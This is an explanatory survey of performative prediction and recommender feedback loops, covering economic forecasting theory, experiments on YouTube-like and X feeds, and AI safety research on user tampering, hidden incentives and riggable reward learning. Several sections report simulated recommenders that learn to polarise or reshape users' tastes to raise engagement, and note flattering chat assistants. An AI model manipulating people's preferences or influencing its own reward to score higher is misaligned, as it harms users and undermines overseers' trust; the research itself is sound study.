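*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge her more interest, which makes a default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a quiet road and so sends drivers to it, making it busier.

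Economists had argued about this problem for decades. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern claimed that it made economic forecasting impossible, since any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome has upper and lower limits and changes without jumps as the forecast changes. On a square plot of outcome against forecast, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

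That argument proves that a self-consistent forecast exists, but it doesn't say whether anyone would find it. Perdomo and colleagues asked whether ordinary retraining would. In their model, each round fits the program to the data that people produced under the previous version:

next model = the model with the lowest average loss on the data produced under the current model

Loss is a measure of how wrong the predictions are.

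Suppose viewers' average taste for cooking, on some scale, is 1 + 0.5 × the feed's prediction of it, because a higher prediction leads the feed to show cooking more prominently and viewers come to like it more. Before the feed makes any predictions, their taste is 1. The first model, trained on this data, predicts 1, which raises their taste to 1.5. The second predicts 1.5, which raises it to 1.75. Each retraining halves the distance from 2, so their taste approaches 2, where a correct prediction would leave it unchanged because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

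At that point the prediction matches viewers' behaviour exactly, so retraining would change nothing. But their taste was 1 without the system, so half of what the feed now measures is its own effect. The prediction's accuracy therefore doesn't show that viewers already had this taste before they used the feed. Comparing them with a group who had never used it would show how much their taste had changed.

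The predictions in the example settle because a one-point rise in the prediction moves taste by only half a point. If taste were 1 + 1.2 × the prediction, retraining would produce predictions of 1, then 2.2, then 3.64, and they would keep growing. If taste were 1 − 1.2 × the prediction, the predictions would overshoot in alternate directions by increasing amounts.

The general theorem depends on three quantities:

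- ε measures how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values.
- s measures how much the slope of the loss can change when the data move by one unit.

If ε is less than γ/s, retraining converges to a single stable model, and

distance from the stable model after k rounds ≤ (εs/γ)ᵏ × the distance at the start

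In the taste example, with squared error as the loss, γ and s are equal and ε is 0.5, so the bound halves with each round. If the loss is nearly flat around its lowest point, a small change in the data can move the best parameters a long way. Perdomo and colleagues show that if any one of the theorem's assumptions fails, retraining may not converge.

A stable model can have a higher loss than another model. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and their numbers can also describe viewers. Suppose that without a feed, one group clicks on cooking videos 60% of the time and another group 40%, and that each prediction shifts a group's click rate in the same direction by a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50%. Retraining then settles on predictions of 62.5% and 37.5%, which exactly match the resulting click rates. Predicting 66.7% and 33.3% gives a lower squared error,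 although the true rates are then 63.3% and 36.7%. The exaggerated predictions push click rates further from 50%, which makes clicks easier to predict and reduces the loss by more than the exaggeration adds to it.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between improving predictions by learning about people as they are and by steering them towards more predictable behaviour. Retraining is designed only to learn, since each round treats the latest data as given. It can still change people considerably, as the taste example shows, and rewarding a system for the change itself would encourage larger changes.

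Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a calibrated predictor, one whose predicted percentages match what then happens, can even have the highest possible loss of any model once people have responded to it. For example, if viewers click a video exactly as often as the feed predicts, a feed that predicts 50% for everything is perfectly calibrated but makes its viewers as hard to predict as coin tosses. A prediction of 90% would be equally calibrated and leave much less uncertainty.

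The basic theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever people saw before. It therefore leaves out lasting influences such as habits, lost interests and lists of followed accounts, and implies that removing a system would undo its effects. An experiment on X, described below, gives a reason to doubt this implication. Researchers have since extended the theory to populations that respond gradually.

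### Interests that grow with exposure

In the taste example, viewers' interest has a limit. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) examines what happens when it doesn't. The paper represents a user's interest in each item as a number, which can change every time the system shows her the item. Her interests are weakly degenerate if their distance from their starting values eventually exceeds any limit, even if it later shrinks, and strongly degenerate if that distance tends to infinity.

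Roughly, weak degeneracy requires only that showing the item again always has a chance of raising interest when it is above a certain level, and of lowering interest when it is below that level. Strong degeneracy also requires that interest can change only by a limited amount at each step and that, at the extremes, it moves further outwards on average by at least some fixed amount. Both require the system to keep showing the item forever.

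In the paper's simulation, the user clicks an item with the Boltzmann probability for a choice between clicking and ignoring it, where ignoring it is worth 0. For a typical reinforcing item, clicking raises her interest by a small step and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount. If her interest starts at 0.5, she clicks 62% of the time, so her interest rises more often than it falls. With a step of 0.01 and no chance variation, 500 showings would raise her click rate to about 98%. If her interest started at −0.5, it would fall just as fast.

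Jiang and colleagues ran five recommenders for 5,000 rounds, each showing 5 of 100 items per round. Interests degenerated under all five, but by far the most slowly under the one that chose items at random. Under the other four, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that exposure reinforced most. Interests degenerated fastest under a recommender that was given how strongly exposure reinforced interest in each item, and next fastest under one that was given only the user's current interests. They degenerated more slowly under two standard methods that learned from clicks while trying out less familiar items.

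This suggests that better predictions can speed up the narrowing, since a more accurate system finds what she will click sooner. But adding a little noise to the recommender that had access to her current interests made them degenerate faster, because the noise led it to items that reinforced themselves more strongly than its usual choices. The process slowed down only when more noise was added.

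Random screens are useful for measuring preferences, but on their own they don't stop interests from becoming ever more extreme in this model. Jiang and colleagues found that continually adding new items helped more, because the system could then limit how often it showed any one of them. With a growing catalogue, random choice and one of the learning methods prevented this degeneration. The other learning method needed the catalogue to grow at a constant rate, and the two recommenders with inside knowledge caused degeneration at every rate tested.

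These results follow from how the simulated user responds. In a simpler version of the model, her next interest is (1 + k) × her current interest + b. If k is 0.1, interest typically grows without limit. If k is −0.5 and b is 1, it settles at 2, by the same arithmetic as the taste example. Someone who gets bored of bread videos has a negative k. Jiang and colleagues say that a recommender can only speed up or slow down a process that depends on the user. Their paper has no data on real people's k. They acknowledge that interests are hidden and that they treated every item as independent, so watching bread videos doesn't affect the simulated user's interest in cake.

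Observational evidence is mixed. One study of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, found that both the recommendations and the films people watched became less varied over time. Other researchers found evidence against this narrowing in online news. Because narrowing can have several causes, experiments are more useful for identifying the cause.

### Displayed ratings and AI judgements

Some systems show people how much they are predicted to like an item, for example as a number of stars. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) reports three laboratory experiments, the first two on television programmes, that tested whether seeing these predictions changes how much people like what they consume. The suspected mechanism was anchoring, in which the first number people see pulls their own estimates towards it. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt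 and colleagues, 2019) summarises earlier research as showing that online recommendations significantly influence both people's ratings and their economic behaviour.

What people will pay is stronger evidence of their preferences than their ratings, since someone might give four stars just to be agreeable. In a song-buying study by Adomavicius, Curley, Bockstedt and Zhang, each extra star in the displayed recommendation raised the amount people were willing to pay by 10–15%, according to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School of Management. This doesn't prove that they liked the song more, because they may have treated the stars as information about its quality, which would be a change in belief.

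The effect of anchoring over repeated rounds depends on its form. Suppose a viewer would give a type of programme 3 stars without seeing a prediction, and a displayed prediction pulls her rating a fifth of the way towards it. If the system shows 4, she gives 3.2. If it learns only from her latest rating, it shows 3.2 for the next programme of that type, and she gives 3.04. The error shrinks towards zero because the pull weakens as the prediction approaches her own opinion. In the taste example, a higher prediction made viewers like cooking more regardless of what they had liked before, so that loop settled on the wrong value. Even when the loop corrects itself, her rating of 3.2 stays in the log and may affect predictions for other people.

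In a series of experiments with 1,401 participants, Glickman and Sharot (2024, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*) found that AI systems amplified the biases they learned from people, and that people who interacted with biased systems became more biased themselves. The effect was significantly greater than when people interacted with each other, and participants often didn't realise how much the AI had influenced them.

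Suppose an AI trained on people's judgements exaggerates their bias by 20%, and people who use it then move halfway towards its answers. Their bias grows by 10%. If the next AI trains on their new judgements, it grows by another 10%, just as the cooking odds did in the feed. If the AI had reproduced their bias exactly, their bias would have stayed the same. The real numbers may differ, and bias can't grow forever on a bounded scale, but Glickman and Sharot think small errors can become much larger in this way.

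The Debrief, a science news site, reports that participants were less likely to be influenced by the AI's answers when the researchers told them that the answers came from another person. It also quotes Glickman as saying that accurate AI systems improved people's judgements. These experiments concern how people perceive and judge things, so they are better evidence about beliefs than about wants. Others can check whether a person has overestimated how sad a face looks, but it is much less clear how much that person should like cooking videos.

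### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

The best-known worry about feeds is that a video site will learn which way someone leans politically, recommend increasingly one-sided videos, and gradually make her more extreme. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that tested this with nearly 9,000 people, using an imitation of YouTube.

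A 2023 working paper from the same project, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, describes three experiments with 7,851 participants, one about gun control and two about the minimum wage. Each person started with a video that argued for one side, then chose from four recommendations, and watched up to five videos in total. For half of the participants, two of the four recommendations supported the side of the video they had just watched and two opposed it. For the other half, three supported it and one opposed it. The videos and the links between them came from YouTube, but the researchers chose which ones to display.

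Compared with balanced recommendations, the slanted ones raised the share of liberal videos chosen by participants who were already liberal by 5 percentage points, and lowered it among conservatives by 13 points. Much of this could come simply from which videos people were shown, since Liu and colleagues calculate that people choosing at random would have shifted by about 12 points.

Participants with moderate views provided a cleaner test, because the researchers randomly gave them a liberal or a conservative first video. With slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video went on to choose far fewer liberal ones. With balanced recommendations, the first video made no detectable difference to later choices. This suggests that one video changed the options a slanted system offered, but didn't detectably increase participants' preference for similar videos.

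Most comparisons between slanted and balanced recommendations showed no significant effect on participants' views about the issue, trust in the media or hostility towards the other party. The exceptions were in one minimum-wage experiment, where slanted recommendations made opinions more conservative by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 among conservatives, and by 0.05 among moderates who began with a conservative video. The samples were large enough to rule out big effects on similar people over such a short time.

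Participants in the published study watched for only 23 minutes on average, however, according to the University of Pennsylvania, where some of the researchers work. The recommendations in the 2023 experiments also depended only on the current video, not on what the person had watched before, so the feedback loop that worries critics could barely start. Liu and colleagues say their results don't rule out effects from longer exposure or on particularly susceptible people.

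### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, studied a real feed for longer. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added posts from other accounts. Working without X's help, the researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

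Before the experiment, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one. To measure the effect of turning the algorithm on, the researchers compared people who switched from the chronological feed with those who stayed on it. They made the same comparison among people who started on the algorithmic feed to measure the effect of turning it off.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
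|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

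All the effects of turning the algorithm on in this table are statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off are. A combined index of opinions on policy and current events moved in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations when people turned the algorithm on, and by an insignificant 0.02 when they turned it off. Sample size doesn't explain the difference, because the comparison for turning it off included more people (3,759, against 1,206 for turning it on). Neither change had a significant effect on which party people identified with or on hostility between parties.

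The most likely explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. It showed users more posts by conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed did, and far fewer by news organisations. People who turned it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds that participants had, or would have had, at the end of the experiment. The feeds of people who had turned the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never left the chronological feed.

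A return to the chronological feed would not have restored the posts the user used to see, because the rule for ordering posts would be the same as before but the user's list of accounts would have changed. This contradicts the simplest version of performative prediction, in which the same system always produces the same data.

The experiment doesn't quite show that the effects on opinion were irreversible, because no participant turned the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again. The people who turned it off had mostly been using it by default, and they may differ from those who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and other measured differences, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it. Switching the same people on and then off would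 test the explanation more directly.

Other limits affect how far the result generalises. The effects seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure. About 85% of participants said they had mostly or always stayed on their assigned feed, but for most of them the researchers had only this self-report. The study measured one platform in one summer, and a platform's algorithm or its owner's priorities can change at any time. The study also doesn't establish why the algorithm favoured conservative posts, which may have been a side effect of promoting posts that people engage with.

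### Why the experiments disagree

The political experiments on X lasted seven weeks, while the sessions on the imitation YouTube lasted 23 minutes. Duration can't fully explain the different results, because people who turned off X's algorithm also spent seven weeks on a different feed and their opinions didn't change. The experiments also differed in how long a participant's choices could affect what she saw. A user of X who follows an activist in July will still see that activist's posts in September, but nothing a participant did on the imitation YouTube could affect what she saw after the session.

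This could also explain an earlier result from the 2020 American election, when researchers working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. The change altered the political content people saw and reduced how much they used the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. As Gauthier and colleagues point out, that experiment only turned an algorithm off, and turning X's algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions either. Experiments in which people stopped using Facebook altogether did find some political effects. This fits the same explanation, because people who leave the platform lose the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm, but they also lose everything else on it, so the effects could have other causes.

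Results also depend on which opinions a study measures. The YouTube experiments asked about gun control and the minimum wage, on which many Americans had settled opinions, while the clearest results on X concerned a war and criminal investigations that were in the news at the time. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take longer than a few weeks to change. However, Gauthier and colleagues cite another independent experiment on X that did change how people felt about the other party, using a browser extension that moved hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down the feed. That experiment targeted the posts most likely to provoke such feelings, whereas switching between X's two feeds changed many kinds of content at once.

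The accounts a user follows are especially hard to interpret as evidence of her preferences. When she clicks on a recommended post, an observer knows she is responding to what the algorithm displayed and can correct for that. Following an account looks like a free and considered choice, and months later the log may no longer show whether the algorithm suggested it. An observer who infers her politics from the accounts she follows will then mistake some of the algorithm's past influence for her own preference.

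## When a system scores higher by changing the person

X's algorithm may have shifted people's opinions purely as a side effect of promoting posts they engage with. In other cases, changing people could improve a system's score. For example, a feed scored on how well it predicts clicks does better if its viewers become more predictable.

A system that earns points for clicks can similarly score higher by changing people's tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. In their 2022 paper on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues mention that there may be more content for some tastes, and that people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

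A recommender trained by reinforcement learning might learn to choose content for its long-term influence on users as well as for its fit with their current interests. Stuart Russell made this argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) summarise it this way in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter had raised the concern in 2017 in *Unknowable Manipulators*, a paper on social networks. This could happen without the builders intending it and without the program having a concept of a person. A user's tastes help determine the program's future reward, so a program that searches for actions with good long-term results may find some that work by changing those tastes.

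### Whether an incentive exists, and whether a system acts on it

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) separates three claims about incentives. An incentive for a behaviour is "present" if the behaviour would raise the system's score. It is "revealed" to a learning algorithm if the algorithm would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is "pursued" if the trained system behaves that way.

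A feed that is scored on the accuracy of its predictions has an incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict. If the algorithm gets no information about how its choices affect who comes back, it can't learn to do this, and the incentive stays hidden. An algorithm that gets this information may still not pursue the incentive, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which videos make people leave. Researchers routinely hide incentives of this kind. For example, a model would score better if it memorised the answers to its final test, so they keep the test out of the training data.

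Krueger and colleagues introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in an algorithm's input data caused by its own outputs. In a feed, the shift can happen because different people start using it or because the same people's interests change. The shift can also be desirable, as when a collision alarm changes its own data because drivers who hear it avoid the crash.

Hiding an incentive to change people doesn't guarantee that they stay the same, because a system can change them by accident. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper on changeable reward functions includes such accidents in its definition of influence incentives. Under this definition, an objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. In the paper's example, a system is rewarded only for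 acting randomly. If its random actions happen to change people, the objective creates an influence incentive, even though changing them doesn't increase the system's reward.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Carroll and colleagues work with a Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), a Markov decision process in which the person's reward function can change. It has a separate reward function R_θ for each cognitive state θ the person might be in, and its transition rule gives

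P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

where s is the situation and a is the system's action. The system's action can therefore change the person as well as the situation.

Two cognitive states can give different scores to the same event, so nobody can say which policy is best without first deciding whose scores count. Recommenders that maximise engagement over time make this decision implicitly. Each click comes from the person as she is at that moment, so the total is

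score = sum over all steps t of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where θₜ is her cognitive state at step t. This is one of eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

They illustrate the problem with a man called Bob. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and if the system does nothing, he returns to his original state. In his original state, Bob scores being shown the content at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he scores it at +100. The system therefore loses 100 points when it first shows him the content, then gains 100 at each step that it keeps showing it.

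| Steps counted | Total if the system always shows conspiracy content | Total if it always does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

The last column assumes that doing nothing is worth 10 points a step to the original Bob, as in another example from Carroll and colleagues with the same mathematical structure. If doing nothing were worth 0, the two policies would tie at two steps, and showing conspiracy content would still score higher from three steps on.

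The original Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy content even when he would believe it, so by his standards the ten-step total is −1,000 instead of 800.

Even if the numbers are right, Carroll and colleagues argue, concluding that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist assumes that a point from the original Bob is worth the same as a point from the later Bob. If the original Bob knew how the system added up the points, he could protect himself by scoring the first showing at −10,000. But the later Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could keep adjusting their scores forever.

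An example with the same structure as Bob's involves Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges. Many people would approve of influencing Diana and disapprove of influencing Bob, even though the system scores higher by influencing either one. We therefore can't tell from the score alone whether the influence is objectionable.

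Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result about long horizons. Suppose a person has two possible reward functions, chance plays no part, and the system can switch her permanently from the first to the second. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward per step after the switch than it ever could without it, then every best policy switches her when the horizon is long enough.

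Switching her loses a limited number of points, but the gain continues at every later step. If the switch loses 500 points and then earns one extra point per step, the system recovers the loss after 500 steps. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he changes back when the system stops, but the same reasoning applies. The theorem doesn't show how often real people meet its condition. A change that left someone harder to please would lower the average, so under the theorem the system would have no reason to cause it.

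### Why a short horizon is no cure

An obvious remedy is to make the system myopic, so that it counts only its score on the present step. Shortening the horizon removes some incentives to influence the person. A system that counts five steps can't learn a kind of influence that takes ten, and when influence takes fewer than five, the system has less time to make up for any score it lost along the way.

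A short horizon can also hide the harm that influence does later. In Carroll and colleagues' example, clickbait gets more engagement than ordinary news at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the feed. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a viewer who trusts the feed gives a news video 5 points and a clickbait video 8. Once clickbait has disappointed her, she gives every video 1 point.

A myopic feed picks clickbait because it scores 8 points and news scores 5. A feed that counts two steps gets 9 points if it starts with clickbait and 13 if it shows news first and clickbait second, so it starts with news. If it makes a new two-step plan after every video, it shows news every time and never shows the clickbait. But if its task has a fixed end, it will show clickbait as the last video, when no later loss of trust can affect its score.

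YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that its test succeeded. But they warn that a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may also let a system discover how to make its users addicted.

A system can have an incentive to influence a person only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed example, leaving the person alone earns 1 point a step. Influencing her loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by a point each time. Over five steps, influence earns 4 points in total, compared with 5 for leaving her alone. Over six steps, it earns 10, compared with 6. Influence remains the better policy up to 15 steps, after which the falling rewards bring its total below that of leaving her alone. Shortening the horizon from 20 steps to 10 would therefore create an incentive to influence her.

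It is also unclear what doing nothing means for a feed, which has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a feed based on users' votes would probably show news by default. They admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary. With a different baseline, the same feed could count as having more or less influence on its users.

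### How selection can undo myopia

Even a system designed to pursue only present reward may learn to sacrifice it for future reward. Krueger and colleagues built two small tests for this. In the first, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces the error later. A program passes the test if it always makes the best prediction for the present round.

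The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the program plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but over many rounds a program that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. A myopic program should defect, so the program fails the test if it mostly cooperates. Cooperating is like showing a viewer something she is less likely to click today so that she will click more tomorrow.

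Programs trained the standard way passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, then randomly adjusts settings such as how fast each copy learns. With large populations, the programs often failed. They also failed more often when the intervals were shorter, because selection happened more times.

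Each program still counted only its present reward, but population-based training could favour programs that had benefited from their own earlier moves. For example, a program that happens to cooperate repeatedly scores 0, while one that defects repeatedly scores −0.5, so the training may copy the first and discard the second.

The programs sometimes failed even when selection happened after every round, so a longer time scale can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a program that is cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous round, and that this earlier cooperation raises its current score.

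In a test of this idea without population-based training, Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth, still cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it was set to count only the present reward. Most of its cooperative moves followed other cooperative moves, and most of its defections followed defections, so its estimates mixed up the value of a move with the value of the situation in which it usually made that move. Leaving out population-based training therefore does not guarantee that a system will pass the test.

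The proposed remedy is context swapping, which moves the programs around between copies of the environment. A program that gives up reward to improve its environment then has to move on, so the next program there gets the benefit. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of standard training, except in a small population with very frequent selection, where programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

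Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news feed in which showing a user a type of article always increased that user's interest in it. Users also became more or less loyal to the feed depending on how much they liked the top article. Population-based training made the feed's predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, only one type of user typically remained.

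The extra shift appeared only among feeds that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Below that level, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. Context swapping did not work well in this simulation, so success on the small tests was a poor guide to whether it would work in a feed.

Something similar could happen at a company that runs several versions of a feed for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement. Even if each version were optimised only for the next click, the monthly comparison could favour a version whose users had become easier to please. Context swapping would move users between versions during the month so that no version kept the users it had changed.

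### A recommender that learned to polarise its users

In work first presented in 2021, Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a recommender meant to plan ahead. They describe its possible incentives with a causal influence diagram, which uses squares for the system's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else that matters. An arrow from one shape to another means that the first can affect the second.

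The simplest diagram of a feed has a chain from each recommendation to the record of the user's clicks, and from that record to the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that it needs another circle for the opinions and interests that the record doesn't show. For example, two students might click on the same three articles about student politics, one because he is interested in politics and the other because his friends are in the photos. Their records are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

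Adding this circle creates a second route to the reward:

recommendation → user's later interests → later clicks → reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a recommender increases engagement by changing its users. Removing click records from the system's information would prevent this, but the system could no longer learn which recommendations succeed.

The arrows show only that the route exists. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can also score higher by changing the user's interests. A trained system "exploits" it if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend in a world where recommendations had no effect on interests. Applying the second definition requires a comparison with that imaginary world, which is easy to simulate but impossible to create on a real platform.

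Their simulation shows each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts out clicking 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Whenever users on the left or right see a post from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on posts from their own side rises, up to 75%. The researchers based this rule loosely on studies showing that exposure to opposing views can make people more polarised.

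They trained a Q-learning recommender on five types of user and tested it 10,000 times on each type. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring what they liked, mostly by showing them centrist and left-wing posts. In the second quarter, it mainly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, it mainly showed them left-wing posts, which they were now more likely to click than at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom it could not polarise, it mostly showed them what they already liked.

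A rough calculation shows why this increases total clicks. Suppose seven right-wing posts are enough to raise the strong-left user's click rate on left-wing posts from 40% to 75%. Showing her those seven posts instead of left-wing ones loses about 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 clicks at her starting rates. The 15 left-wing posts in the second half then produce 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 extra clicks. Seven posts would probably have a much smaller effect on real users. In the experiments on the imitation YouTube, changing the balance of political videos for a whole session had little effect on most people's views.

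The recommender used the same three phases with types of user that were not in its training data. It also learned much the same policy each time the researchers retrained it, even though a much simpler recommender earned a similar reward. The simpler one picked sources at random for the first ten posts, then stayed with whichever source had the best click rate so far.

Kasirzadeh and Evans find the result more worrying in light of this comparison, because the recommender kept learning to polarise users when a less harmful policy would have done nearly as well. The comparison also suggests that preventing the tampering would have reduced engagement only slightly in this case. The simpler recommender still polarised users a little by chance, because ten random posts would include three or four from the opposing side on average.

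Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, and only the probability of a click changes in their simulated users. The results therefore don't distinguish a user whose political views have changed from one who has become more irritable and clicks on whatever supports her side. Either change would raise the system's reward.

### Users who were built to be changeable

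A sceptic can object that the researchers built the changeable tastes into these simulations. Krueger and colleagues state that they designed their simulated feed to shift its users, and that they were testing whether the training method would make the shift larger. Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed in the rule that opposing posts polarise people, and their recommender learned to use it.

In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues (2022), a recommender could also get more engagement by changing users' tastes. The researchers represented tastes as directions on a circle and made users' choices more reliable in some directions than in others. A long-horizon recommender, which planned for future engagement, moved users' tastes much further than a myopic one, which considered only immediate engagement. It also earned more engagement, averaging 7.49 points per user compared with 5.71. But when the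 researchers scored the same choices by users' original tastes, the long-horizon recommender got −0.08 and the myopic one 1.99.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ. They wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences happens in practice. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues still described it as an open question whether real recommenders trained by reinforcement learning discover harmful long-term strategies. But they pointed to clickbait, and to chat assistants that flatter their users, as documented behaviour that fits the theory.

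These simulations are good evidence that common training methods can learn to change people when this is possible and increases the system's reward. For this to happen on a real platform, content would have to change people's tastes, the change would have to increase the system's reward, and the algorithm would have to detect the connection in noisy data. The experiment on X supports a version of the first condition, since turning the algorithm on changed some people's opinions. It didn't test whether those changes increased the algorithm's reward or whether the algorithm had learned to cause them.

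Higher engagement also would not show whether a recommender had matched people with content better or had changed the people. Platforms including YouTube and Meta have worked on recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, and Carroll and colleagues report significant improvements in real-world performance. Those improvements could come from either effect or both.

A platform could investigate by randomly assigning users to either a long-horizon recommender or a myopic one, then showing both groups the same random screens. If the groups clicked differently on those screens, the choice of horizon would have changed the users in some way. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that experimenting on real users raises ethical questions. Here, the platform would be deliberately giving some users a recommender it suspected of manipulating them, though they might get it anyway if the platform adopted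 it without a test.

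## When a system can influence which goal it learns

Suppose a video feed shows its viewer a monthly survey asking whether she wants more cooking or more news, and its builders score it on how well it gives her what she asked for. If good cooking videos are easier to find, the feed will score higher when she chooses cooking, and it could encourage that answer by showing the survey just after an excellent cooking video. The feeds in the previous section had a fixed reward, such as clicks, and could gain by changing what people want. Here, the viewer's answer determines what the feed is rewarded for, so the feed can gain by influencing her answer even if what she wants stays the same.

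The problem arises when a system pursues a goal while still learning what the goal is, which *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls learning online. If the builders collected all the answers before training the feed, the feed could not influence those answers.

In the paper's model, the system takes an action, observes something, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. The full record is called a history. A learning process is a rule that gives each reward function R a probability for every complete history, written P(R | history). The system then tries to score well on whichever reward function it ends up with:

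value of a policy = sum over histories of P(history | policy) × [sum over R of P(R | history) × R(history)]

The history appears twice inside the brackets. The system's actions affect how much reward it collects, as in any reinforcement learning, and also which reward function measures that reward.

### Asking a parent for career advice

The paper's main example is a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever goal that parent names. Banking is easier, so a child with the banker goal gets a reward of 10, while one with the doctor goal gets 1. Whether asking counts as learning depends on what the child already knows about the parents.

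| What the child knows | Chance of the banker goal after asking the mother | After asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

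A process is uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on facts about the world, and the system's actions merely help it find out what those facts are. Formally, there must be some fixed P(R | world) such that

P(R | history) = sum over worlds of P(R | world) × P(world | history)

Here a "world" specifies how the environment would respond to anything the child did, including what each parent would say if asked. When the parents agree, there are two possible worlds, and the child can find out which one it is in by asking either parent.

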